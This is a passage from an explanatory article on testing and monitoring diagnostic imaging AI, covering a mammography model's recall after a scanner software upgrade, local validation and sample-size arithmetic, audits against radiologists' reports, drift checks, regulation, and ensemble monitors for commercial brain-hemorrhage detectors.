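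A mammography machine's software turns raw detector readings into a picture and adjusts features such as contrast. The upgrade included several enhancements to this processing, but the researchers didn't establish which of them raised Mia's scores. A person looking at the new images would see the same breast, perhaps a little more clearly. A network's score depends on the pixel values, and nothing in its training makes it ignore a change in processing that was absent from the training images.

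Kheiron then calculated a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old one and 0.4319 for the new one. It needed 35 extra cancer cases from one of the upgraded machines because the service had found so few since the upgrade. On 45,444 exams set aside for testing, Mia now recalled 13.0% of the women and found 277 of 303 cancers, while the first reader had recalled 5.4% and found 261. Mia's recall rate was still above the UK's limit of 9%, so the researchers thought it would work best alongside human readers.

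The new thresholds reduced false alarms but also made Mia miss more cancers. At the preset threshold, it had found 298 of the same 303 cancers. It now missed 26, 21 more than before, and at least seven of these were 15 mm or larger. Routine reading had found all of them, and some may have been easy cases, but size alone doesn't prove it. But Mia flagged all three of the interval cancers that reviewers judged clearly visible on the earlier mammogram, which routine reading had passed as normal.

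Mia's high recall rate had two causes, an unsuitable preset threshold and the software upgrade. About 82% of the exams came from before the upgrade. Even if Mia had recalled every woman examined after the upgrade, it must have recalled at least 36% of those examined earlier with the preset threshold. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guide for UK hospitals, however, presents the case as a single event in which the upgrade tripled the recall rate to nearly 50%. A single test before use would have exposed the unsuitable threshold, but only repeated testing would have exposed the effect of the upgrade.

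Google's model has the same problem as Mia. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on 115,973 exams from five NHS screening services. The model recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Aberdeen, and 6.3% of those examined on an older Hologic machine.

The upgrade in Aberdeen raised the model's scores, so it would have caused many more false alarms, which staff would soon have noticed. An upgrade that lowered scores would be more dangerous. The model would miss more cancers, as the Adelaide hip model missed more fractures at Stanford, and the lower recall rate might look like an improvement.

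### Local validation, step by step

Local validation means testing a model on the scans, machines and patients of the hospital that will use it. A review of how to introduce AI in radiology, *Does It Work, Help, and Stay* (2025), puts this step before deployment, with checks on the model's value and safety continuing afterwards.

The hospital should first select recent scans in consecutive order, because hand-picking tends to leave out the awkward ones. The Aberdeen researchers left out only 3.9% of exams on the maker's advice. The scans should come from every machine and software version in use, and cover every kind of patient whose scans the model will check.

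The Royal College of Radiologists illustrates the last point with the case of a child who has bleeding in the brain. The emergency department uses AI to move urgent head scans to the front of the queue, but the product isn't approved for children and doesn't prioritize the child's scan. The radiographer who takes the scan notices the abnormality but says nothing, assuming the AI will flag it, and the report comes hours late. A test on adult scans could not have revealed this problem. The College advises hospitals to have the maker confirm in writing which patients the product is for.

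Next, the hospital needs a reference standard, meaning a source of correct answers. The best sources are tissue samples and what later happened to the patient. The choice can greatly change the results. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at screening, their model's sensitivity was 91.3%. When they also counted cancers found over the next 39 months, it was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The longer follow-up adds many cancers that were faint or invisible at the time of the scan.

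Neither figure measures how well the model does on easy cases, because a tissue sample confirms that a patient had cancer but not that the cancer was easy to see on the scan. The hospital can check this by giving several radiologists the scans in which the model missed cancer, mixed with other scans so that they don't know which ones it missed. If nearly all the radiologists confidently find the cancer in a scan the model got wrong, the model has failed on an easy case.

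The hospital or the maker then sets the threshold. If the aim is to recall 6% of patients, staff can sort the scores of 10,000 consecutive exams and put the threshold just below the 600th highest. They then use a separate set of exams to count the diseased scans that score below it. Kheiron calculated the Aberdeen thresholds, and the researchers there doubted that many screening centers would have enough data or expertise to do it themselves. They suggested that a national set of images could help.

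The next step is shadow mode, in which the hospital runs the model on live scans but hides the results from clinicians. Google's model ran this way at 12 London screening sites for about two months from late 2023. Kelly and colleagues had set its thresholds using images from around 2016. In the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. No clinician acted on the model's results, so nobody had an unnecessary test because of them.

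The team reset the thresholds, aiming to keep the model's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. For the rest of the trial, the first readers' recall rate was 4.7% at both services. The model's was 6.7% at one, which met the target, and 10.0% at the other, which did not. The AUC was 0.98 in both the older data and the live trial, so it would not have revealed the problem.

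In shadow mode, the hospital can also compare the model's readings with human readings that the AI can't have influenced. In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024), a Birmingham screening service ran Mia silently for eight months and reviewed cases where the model and the readers disagreed. In that time, the readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer.

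Finally, the hospital should repeat the test after any change to the scanner, its software or the AI. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of software that counts and measures lung nodules on CT scans. After an update, a hospital ran the old and new versions on the same scans, and their nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. For about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. The comparison doesn't show which version was right, but a hospital couldn't have relied on its validation of the old version to judge the new one.

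### How many scans it takes to see a rare failure

Two months of shadow-mode testing in London included 73 cancers, which is enough to reveal a bad threshold but far too few to reveal a rare failure on easy cases.

Suppose that a model misses 1 in 200 plain positive scans, meaning scans with disease that nearly any qualified reader would find. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of plain positive scans in the test, then

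chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1/200, the hospital needs about 600 plain positive scans for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It has to test about 30,000 scans in total if plain positives make up 2% of them.

A test with no mistakes is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* cases, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, it is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

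| Plain positive scans tested | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1 in 200 | Highest plausible failure rate if there were none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 3% |
| 300 | 78% | 1% |
| 600 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Collecting enough cases is harder in breast screening, because cancer is rare. The Aberdeen service found 450 cancers in three years, so it would need about four years and 75,000 exams to collect 600, and many of those wouldn't be plain to see. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring a model's sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers in each group of patients, or 10,000 to 15,000 exams. A failure rate of 1 in 200 is half a percentage point, a tenth of that margin.

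The formula assumes that the test scans are a fair sample of the scans the model will read later. If the failure depends on a machine that the hospital buys next year, testing more scans from this year's machines won't reveal it. A single failure among 600 scans is also easy to overlook, because it leaves the sensitivity at 99.8%. Someone still has to open the image, as Oakden-Rayner did in the algorithmic audit of the hip model.

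### A test set of plain, severe and odd cases

A hospital may already have 600 plain positives in its archive. Staff can search old reports for displaced hip fractures, large collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, or large breast masses with classic signs of cancer. Several radiologists then read each scan without seeing the original report, and the hospital keeps the scans that nearly all the radiologists read correctly and confidently. This takes much less work than finding the correct answers for 30,000 consecutive scans.

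The set should also include unusual cases and severe ones, where a miss could kill or disable someone. Candidates from the earlier cases include metal implants, bones deformed by disease, mammograms blurred by movement, and scans stored the wrong way round.

The variety of a test set can matter more than its size. Suppose a model always fails on one type of scan, which makes up 1 in 200 plain positives. A random sample of 100 plain positives has only a 39% chance of including that type. A set with two scans of each of 50 listed types is certain to include it if it is on the list. But the list can only include types people think of, and nobody would have thought to list chest drains before Oakden-Rayner noticed them. A hospital therefore also needs a large random sample.

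A set like this doesn't show how often the model will fail in practice, because the mix of scans is artificial. It also becomes less useful if the maker trains the model on the images.

Whether old images are useful for testing after an upgrade depends on what the hospital upgraded. If the AI changed, staff can run the new version on the old images and compare its answers with the previous version's. If the scanner's software changed, the old images can't show the effect. Mia would have given stored Aberdeen mammograms the same scores before and after the upgrade, because neither the model nor those images had changed. The hospital needs images made with the new software, or stored raw data that the new software can process again.

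UK breast screening already has something close to a ready-made set in its quality assurance scheme, where trained readers interpret test mammograms. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* compares two versions of a commercial AI with a large group of readers on such a set. Readers may recall more women in a test than they would at work, because they know the set contains many cancers. But with so many readings of each exam, a hospital could pick out the cancers that nearly everyone found and check whether the new version finds them too.

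Comparing the versions case by case matters because an overall improvement can hide new failures. In another comparison, the old version of a mammography model gave a high risk score to 642 of 737 cancers found at screening, and the new version gave one to 689. The increase of 47 could mean that the new version added 47 cancers to those scored as high risk and dropped none, or that it added 67 and dropped 20.

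### Comparing the AI with the radiologist's report

A radiologist writes a report on most scans anyway, so a hospital already has second opinions to compare with the output of a model in use. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the US and Europe. The most common way these radiologists monitored AI was to compare its past results with the reports by hand.

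Comparing a model's output with radiologists' reports is a good way to find its failures on easy cases, because the reports are usually right about those cases. Suppose radiologists report 99% of obvious collapsed lungs and 70% of faint ones, and a model misses 10 obvious ones and 100 faint ones. If the model's errors are unrelated to the radiologists', the reports will reveal nearly all of the 10 obvious misses but only about 70 of the faint ones. Models and doctors tend to make errors on the same scans, so the reports will probably reveal even fewer of the faint misses.

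The Royal College of Radiologists sets out a simple and a more thorough version of a protocol for auditing a model that detects pneumothorax. The hospital runs the audit in shadow mode and repeats it once clinicians can see the results.

In the simple version, staff review every chest X-ray the AI flagged over a set period and count the false alarms. They don't review the X-rays the AI passed as normal, so they can't find a pneumothorax it missed, however obvious. To detect failures on easy cases, a hospital needs the thorough version.

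For that, software searches the reports for the word "pneumothorax", leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and matches each report with the AI's result. A radiologist then reviews the X-rays on which the two disagree. An invented example with 10,000 X-rays shows how it works:

| | Report says pneumothorax | Report says none |
|---|---|---|
| AI says pneumothorax | 150 | 120 |
| AI says none | 30 | 9,700 |

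The radiologist has to review only the 150 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed. Suppose the review confirms a pneumothorax in 28 of the 30 that only the report flagged and in 10 of the 120 that only the AI flagged. If the AI and the report were right whenever they agreed, the 150 cases that both flagged bring the total to 150 + 28 + 10 = 188 pneumothoraces. The AI found 160 of them, a sensitivity of 85%. The College also recommends calculating the "enhanced detection rate", the share of all confirmed cases that the AI found and the report missed, which here is 10 ÷ 188, or 5.3%.

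Failures on easy cases will turn up among the 28 confirmed misses, so the reviewer should record how obvious each one was. The audit can't reveal a pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist missed, because it would be among the 9,700 X-rays that nobody reviews. If there were 12 such misses, the AI's true sensitivity would be 80%. They would mostly be hard cases, but they could include a finding that radiologists overlook because they aren't looking for it, like the gorilla.

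If the disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises between two audits, for example from 3% to 8%, the College suggests that the hospital investigate. What such a rise means depends on the number of cases. With 100 cases in each audit, disagreements would increase from 3 to 8, which could easily be chance. With 500 cases, they would increase from 15 to 40, which is very unlikely to be chance. Even then, the rate doesn't show whether the AI is missing more pneumothoraces, raising more false alarms, or behaving as before while the radiologists have changed.

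The disagreement rate is also poor at detecting rare failures. If an update made the AI miss two more obvious cases out of 500, the rate would rise only from 3.0% to 3.4%, and nobody would investigate. A reviewer who looked at each case of disagreement would see both misses.

The comparison works best in shadow mode, when the AI runs without radiologists seeing its results. Once radiologists can see the results, automation bias may lead some of them to repeat the AI's mistakes in their reports, and the comparison will then miss those mistakes. A hospital can limit this by having radiologists record their own reading of some scans before they see the AI's.

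Asking clinicians to rate the AI's answers gives less reliable results. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports 638 ratings of heart imaging models at a Montreal hospital, of which 78.1% were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for missing an important finding and 19 were for using the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. But clinicians rated only 14.9% of the results and tended to review the flagged and disputed ones, so the ratings are useful for finding individual errors but don't measure accuracy.

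If the AI clears normal scans on its own, as ChestLink does in Lithuania, there is no radiologist's report to compare its result with. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random sample of the X-rays the AI calls normal. The sample would have to be large. If the AI cleared 20,000 X-rays a year and 20 of them contained an obvious abnormality, a 5% sample of 1,000 X-rays would include one of the 20 on average, and none about 36% of the time.

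### Watching for drift

An audit takes staff time, so hospitals also use automatic checks for drift, a change over time in patients, machines or software that can alter a model's results. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as older patients or a new scanner. The Aberdeen upgrade is an example.
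- Label shift is a change in how common the disease is, as when flu season begins.
- Concept drift is a change in the link between the image and the correct answer, for instance because new guidelines redefine the disease.

Software checks the inputs by comparing recent scans with older ones. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses a measurement such as image brightness. For each brightness value, it calculates the share of older scans and the share of recent scans that fall below it, then reports the largest gap between the two shares. If 20% of last year's scans and 50% of this month's fall below the same brightness, the largest gap is at least 0.30. With a few hundred scans in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

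A change in the inputs doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test of whether accuracy has fallen by more than the hospital has decided it can tolerate. That test needs correct diagnoses, which may arrive months later or never.

The Mayo Clinic is one of the few hospital groups that have published their experience with this kind of monitoring. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 in-house models that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software counts the runs, tracks failures and raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range.

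Most of the problems it caught were technical. The weekly count for one model dropped to zero because someone had changed the name of a type of MRI scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to the model. Another model often crashed on images from a new kind of CT scanner, and the team traced this to images that were too large or sliced too thinly. These problems matter because staff took a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries without that model and 19 minutes with it. But most of the 17 models outline organs or process images, so the experience provides little evidence about missed diagnoses.

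A hospital can also monitor the model's outputs, usually by tracking the share of scans it flags. A control chart plots this share over time, with limits above and below the expected value, often set three standard deviations away. If a mammography machine handles 1,000 exams a month and the model normally flags 11% of them, the expected number of flags is 110 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the limits are roughly 80 and 140. If an upgrade raises the rate to 30%, the model flags 300 exams in the first month, which exceeds the upper limit and triggers an alert.

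The same chart is almost useless for detecting failures on easy cases. Those 1,000 exams contain about eight cancers, of which perhaps two are large and obvious. If the model missed every large cancer, the number of flags would fall from 110 to 108, well within the chart's limits. If it missed only 1 in 200 large cancers, a miss would occur less than once every eight years on average.

Real figures are also noisier than this example. Kelly and colleagues found large week-to-week differences in the London trial, for both the human readers and the model, and concluded that drift is hard to detect when so few patients have the disease. A model's flag rate can also stay level while the model gets worse, if false alarms and missed cancers increase together.

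For an upgrade like the one in Aberdeen, the best check is probably the simplest one, a program that raises an alert whenever an image header shows a new software version. Every image header included the version, so this program would have caught the change on the first day. The hospital could then have gone back to shadow mode until it had tested the model on the new images. None of these checks would reveal that the model had missed an obvious fracture on an ordinary X-ray from a familiar machine. To catch that kind of error, a hospital has to rely on the report, a purpose-built test set, or a warning about the individual scan.

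### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the law puts most of the duty to monitor AI on the companies that make it, though hospitals have some duties.

Since October 2024, UK hospitals have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionizing radiation. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, it must list the company, the product, the current version, and the years the hospital installed the product and that version. The inventory would help staff notice an update to the AI, but it wouldn't have helped in Aberdeen, where the mammography machines changed and the AI stayed the same. NHS hospitals must also make sure that the maker has a proper monitoring system. They aren't legally required to follow the College's audit protocol, which is professional advice.

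Since June 16, 2025, manufacturers selling medical devices in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use, according to the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator. More changes may follow, as Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) explains how the government intends to act on them, but these plans are not yet duties.

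Dolin and colleagues report that US FDA guidance stresses continued evaluation of medical software, including statistically valid monitoring of its real-world performance. The guidance isn't binding, and practice seems to lag well behind it. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after release in only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

In the European Union, makers must already follow the law on medical devices, and the AI Act will add further requirements. These include monitoring devices after sale, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which will now take effect on August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Hospitals will probably count as "deployers" under the Act,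 according to the International Bar Association's *AI-based medical devices*, and will have their own duties, such as informing staff about the requirements for human oversight.

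## Brain hemorrhage detection, and flagging doubtful results one scan at a time

An audit may reveal a missed diagnosis weeks or months later, which is too late for a patient who is bleeding inside the skull. The bleeding can worsen within hours, and the trapped blood presses on the brain. Emergency departments check for it with a CT scan, and some hospitals run commercial software to detect bleeding on these scans and move those scans up the radiologist's queue. If the software misses a bleed, a warning helps most while the patient is still at the hospital.

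Hospital staff can't easily judge whether a particular result is reliable. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) studied a product that gives a yes or no for each scan and marks the suspicious slices. Its maker doesn't disclose the training data or the network's design, and the hospital gets no score to show whether an answer was borderline. Staff can compare the results with radiologists' reports, but this "can only be performed in a retrospective manner", according to Akshay Chaudhari, a senior author of the study, quoted in Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*.

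### Which bleeds the software misses

Fresh blood is brighter than brain tissue on CT, and a doctor usually spots a large pool of it at once. The blood may lie in the brain tissue, in the fluid-filled space around the brain (a subarachnoid hemorrhage), or just beneath the brain's tough outer covering (a subdural hemorrhage).

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 95.3% for the software, but individual hospitals often get worse results. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on the same 3,902 emergency scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. Aidoc's product found 90.3% of the bleeds, and the other two, whose makers asked to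 remain anonymous, found 63.6% and 61.4%. The on-call doctors, most of whom were still in training, had found 86.4%.

Most of the missed bleeds are small. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, from a UK company that reads scans remotely, the software missed 16 bleeds, and the auditing radiologists rated none of them as significant. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, the AI tool missed 11 bleeds in patients with head injuries, ten of them in the mildest category of a standard severity scale.

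Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, give the most detailed list of missed bleeds. They ran an Aidoc product on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva and hid the results from the doctors. The software missed 53 of 331 bleeds, while the residents (doctors training in radiology) missed 12. Nineteen of the software's 53 misses were fresh subdural bleeds 2 to 5 mm thick, 15 were small patches of subarachnoid blood, and seven were bleeds of 2 to 5 mm in the brain tissue.

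But the list also includes six of the study's eight chronic subdural hemorrhages, in which the blood is weeks old. The residents found all eight. Old blood darkens until it looks much like the brain or the fluid around it. A doctor can still recognize it because it pushes the brain away from the skull, but a network that has mainly learned to detect bright blood has little information it can use. These six are the best candidates for easy cases in the Geneva data. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only eight such patients, and the correct answers came from senior radiologists who had checked the residents' reports and may have been influenced by them.

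A much larger test at Emory University found the same weakness. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) covered 48,208 scans, 3,136 of them with a bleed. The software found 86.8% of fresh bleeds and 66.8% of chronic ones. It found 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 mm and 75.2% of small ones. If every bleed fell into one of these two size groups, the software missed about 39 of roughly 950 large ones.

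The Emory team used GPT-4o to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so some of the software's misses may not be real. If GPT-4o wrongly recorded a bleed in 1% of the roughly 45,000 scans without one, it would have added about 450 nonexistent bleeds, compared with the software's total of about 580 misses. The figure for large bleeds is probably more reliable, because a report that describes a bleed of more than 10 mm is hard to misread.

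*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (2021) also reported some large missed bleeds. The software missed 33 bleeds of up to 18 mm, 17 of which measured at least 5 mm. The radiologists' reports missed 29, but only eight of those measured at least 5 mm. Many of the software's misses lay directly under the skull, where bright bone can hide a thin layer of blood, so even a long bleed can be hard to see. None of these studies had several doctors read the large missed bleeds to find out whether they were obvious.

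The software and the doctors also tended to miss the same bleeds. They had six misses in common in Geneva, and Aidoc's product and the on-call doctors had seven in common in Stockholm. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only about two in each study.

The best evidence that models fail on easy scans comes from false alarms. One of the anonymous products in Stockholm put 85 of its 110 false marks on the falx, a normal fold of tissue between the two halves of the brain, or on the large vein beside it. The other made 17 marks that the reviewers could find nothing to explain. Järlevi and colleagues say that radiologists would easily dismiss many of the false alarms.

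### Adult software and children's scans

Software that works well in adults may fail in children, whose heads look different on CT. The American College of Radiology wrote to the FDA in 2021 about the risks of using AI that nobody has properly tested on children. In 2022 it published a warning about a tool that failed to detect a brain hemorrhage in a child. The Royal College of Radiologists describes this warning but doesn't give the size of the bleed or say whether the child was a real patient, so it isn't clear whether a doctor would have found the scan easy.

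The Royal College's example of a child whose report came hours late, described earlier, is a separate case. The College calls it hypothetical but, in the same appendix, also calls it an "anonymised clinical example", so it is best treated as an illustration of what could go wrong.

The remedy in that example is for the department to move every child's head scan to the top of the list, whatever the scan shows. This rule would also protect a child whose bleed the software had missed. A program could apply it automatically using the patient's age, which the image file normally records. Hospitals can't always rely on the product information to warn them. The College cites a review in which 41% of AI devices were unclear about use in children.

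Extending the software to children aged six and over could leave younger children waiting behind older ones whose scans it had flagged. Sammer, who chairs the American College's working group on pediatric AI, asked in an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026) what would then happen to patients who are still not triaged.

### Warning signs from the scan and the model

An age check is one of the simplest automatic warnings. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends several others that run before the model analyzes the image. Software can confirm that the scan is of the right type and body part, that the scanner settings are within the expected range, and that there isn't too much noise or movement. Checking the scan type and body part would have stopped the cat photograph that chest X-ray classifiers accepted in an earlier example.

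A more general method looks for scans unlike the training data by comparing the values the network computes internally for a new scan with those for the training scans. The software might flag a scan if its distance from the training scans is greater than 99% of the distances among them. This can reveal an unusual implant or a new scanner. But the distance measures only how unusual a scan is, so the method will flag some unusual scans that the model reads correctly and miss some ordinary ones that it gets wrong.

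Another signal is the model's confidence, which depends on how far the score is from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, a score of 0.45 is a doubtful negative and 0.02 is a confident one. Some developers already provide a confidence score. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a hemorrhage detector's confidence score could serve as a threshold for clinical use.

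Training can make this signal misleading. The usual penalty for a scan with a bleed is about 0.1 at a score of 0.90 and 0.01 at a score of 0.99, so training keeps pushing scores toward the extremes even after the network gets the answer right. As a result, the network can give extreme scores to new scans it misreads.

Software can also run the model several times on slightly altered copies of the scan, such as one rotated by two degrees or one made a little brighter. If five copies get scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.80, the answer depends on details that shouldn't matter, and a doctor should check it. Scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 would show that the answer is stable. A related method uses the unaltered scan and switches off a different random part of the network on each run. Hospitals can't do this with a commercial product because they don't have access to the network.

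In 2022 Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker compared methods for detecting a model's errors on medical images and found that the elaborate ones did no better than the plain confidence score. The commercial software in the Stanford work gives only a yes or no, with no confidence score to compare with, so that work doesn't overturn their result.

All of these checks can miss a confident error on an ordinary scan. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.02 to an adult's scan with an obvious bleed, taken on a familiar machine. The score is far from the threshold, a small rotation barely changes it, and nothing about the scan is unusual. The Adelaide model's missed hip fracture may have been an error of this kind. The researchers suspect that a false smooth curve along the bone misled the model, and a slight rotation would have left that curve smooth. A hospital needs a separate reading by a doctor or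 another model to catch such an error.

### Five networks that check a commercial product

Fang and colleagues built a monitor, which they call an ensembled monitoring model, from five other networks with different designs. They trained all five to detect brain hemorrhages using 18,370 scans from a public dataset that the Radiological Society of North America assembled for a 2019 competition. About 41% of the scans showed a bleed. Each network gives its own yes or no, and the monitor counts how many of the five agree with the commercial product.

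The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a bleed.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If the monitor flagged every disagreement, it would catch 454 of the 592 errors (77%). It would also flag 848 of the 2,327 correct results (36%), and doctors would soon tire of the false alarms.

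The paper's counts also imply that the product missed 532 bleeds, for a sensitivity of only about 60%, and raised 60 false alarms. A better product would make fewer errors for the monitor to detect.

To reduce the number of flags, the researchers set stricter rules with advice from radiologists. The doctor sees a red, yellow or green signal beside the product's result. If the product reports a bleed, the signal is red when at most two of the five networks agree. If the product reports no bleed, the signal is red only when all five networks detect one. Green means all five agree with the product, and yellow covers all other cases.

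How well the red signal works depends on how common bleeds are. At Stanford, 34.8% of inpatient scans showed a bleed, compared with 6.5% of emergency department scans. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled their data to imitate rates of 30%, 15% and 5%. We can use the percentages they reported to estimate the results for "no bleed" answers in every 1,000 scans.

| Scans with a bleed | Bleeds the product missed | Missed bleeds with a red signal | Correct "no bleed" results with a red signal |
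|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 121 | 23 | 11 |
| 150 | 61 | 11 | 13 |
| 50 | 20 | 4 | 14 |

The red signal catches only about one in five missed bleeds. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that when bleeds are rare, the false alarms on "no bleed" results often outweigh the benefit. But their comparison gives an unnecessary second look the same weight as a missed brain hemorrhage. Many doctors would probably accept 14 unnecessary looks to find four bleeds.

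The monitor does better when the product reports a bleed that isn't there. In 1,000 scans, 50 of which show bleeds, it would give a red signal to about 11 of the product's 36 false alarms and wrongly flag only one or two correct results. Many emergency departments do many scans and find few bleeds, so this could save doctors a fair amount of checking.

The strict rule may also work better for easy cases than the figure of one in five suggests. In 281 scans that the researchers labeled in detail, blood volume was the main influence on the networks' agreement when a bleed was present, and they agreed more on large bleeds. If the product missed a large, obvious bleed, all five networks would probably detect it and the signal would turn red. The missed bleeds without a red signal would then be mostly faint ones. This is only an inference, because the paper doesn't give the sizes of the missed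 bleeds that the red signal caught.

According to Carey, a monitor trained on 4,592 scans did almost as well as one trained on 18,370, so a hospital might not need the larger number to build its own. The hospital would still need to test the monitor on local patients, because the 2026 policy brief reports that performance varied with gender, age and race, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data.

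### When all the networks are wrong

All five networks agreed with the product that there was no bleed for 117 of the 532 missed bleeds (22%). If the networks' errors were unrelated, each would have to miss about 74% of the 532 bleeds for all five to miss 22% of them (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Far more likely, some scans were hard for every network. Fang and colleagues found that the errors on which all five networks agreed with the product mostly involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled blood, which would also be hard for a doctor.

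Similar training data could also cause networks to miss the same easy scans. All five networks learned from the same public collection. If it contained few chronic subdural hemorrhages, or if the people who labeled it often overlooked them, all five could miss the kind of bleed that the Geneva residents found and the software didn't. The researchers don't know whether the commercial product also learned from that collection. Using five different designs offers limited protection, because even quite different networks made strongly related errors in the experiment with altered photographs described earlier.

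The researchers also tested the monitor on an open-source hemorrhage detector. This time they trained the detector on one half of the public collection and the monitor on the other, so the two didn't learn from the same scans. But both halves came from the same sources and had the same kind of labels, so any gap in the collection would affect both the detector and the monitor.

But separately developed products don't always share weaknesses. In Stockholm, the product that often mistook the falx or the neighboring vein for blood made 85 false marks there, while the other two made only seven each. A monitor built from either of those two would probably have caught many of the first product's false alarms.

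Shared errors are a particular problem when the signal is green. In 1,000 scans with 50 bleeds, the Stanford figures imply that about 506 "no bleed" results would be green, and about four of those would be wrong. Green results are therefore wrong less often (0.9%) than the product's "no bleed" results overall (2.2%). But Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence, and a doctor who sees six models agree may look less carefully.

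### A monitor trained on the hospital's own scans

A later Stanford monitor uses different training data. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* previews a December 2025 conference talk by Camila Gonzalez, of the same lab. Gonzalez and colleagues collected 4,648 head CT scans from their own hospital, used a language model to extract the diagnoses from the accompanying reports, and retrained an existing image-and-text model on the scans and reports.

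This monitor doesn't give its own yes or no. It converts each scan into a vector, **a**, and compares it with the vector, **b**, of each training scan on which there was no bleed and the product had correctly found none. The measure is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The monitor averages the distance over all these normal training scans. If the product reports no bleed but the average distance is large, the scan doesn't resemble the ones on which that answer was right, and a doctor should look again. This is similar to detecting unfamiliar scans, except that the hospital chooses the comparison scans and doesn't need the product's training data.

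In the test, the commercial product missed 206 of 567 bleeds, a sensitivity of 64%. Adding the monitor raised sensitivity to 75% at one threshold and 81% at another, by catching about 64 (31%) or 98 (48%) of the missed bleeds. Both results are higher than what the red signal of the five-network monitor caught.

But the preview describes the rise in false positives only as moderate, and the added burden depends on the actual number. The product's specificity was already low, at 83%. Suppose the monitor lowered it to 75% while raising sensitivity to 81%. In 1,000 scans, 50 of them with bleeds, it would find about nine more bleeds and raise 76 more false alarms. If specificity fell only to 81%, it would raise 19 more false alarms instead of 76.

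Training on local scans should help the monitor work accurately on scans from the hospital's own machines and patients. It also makes it less likely that the monitor and the product were trained on data with the same gaps. They could still make the same errors on bleeds that radiologists tend to miss, because the monitor was trained on radiologists' reports. This matters less for easy cases, where the reports are usually correct.

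### What a department can do with 118 flags

Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 1,000 scans, and a monitor flags 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct results. The monitor flags 21 errors and 97 correct results, so about 18% of its 118 flags mark actual errors. The other 882 scans contain nine errors, so the error rate among unflagged scans is about 1%, compared with 3% for all scans.

In general, if *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of correct results that it falsely flags, then

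share of flags that are real = *ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

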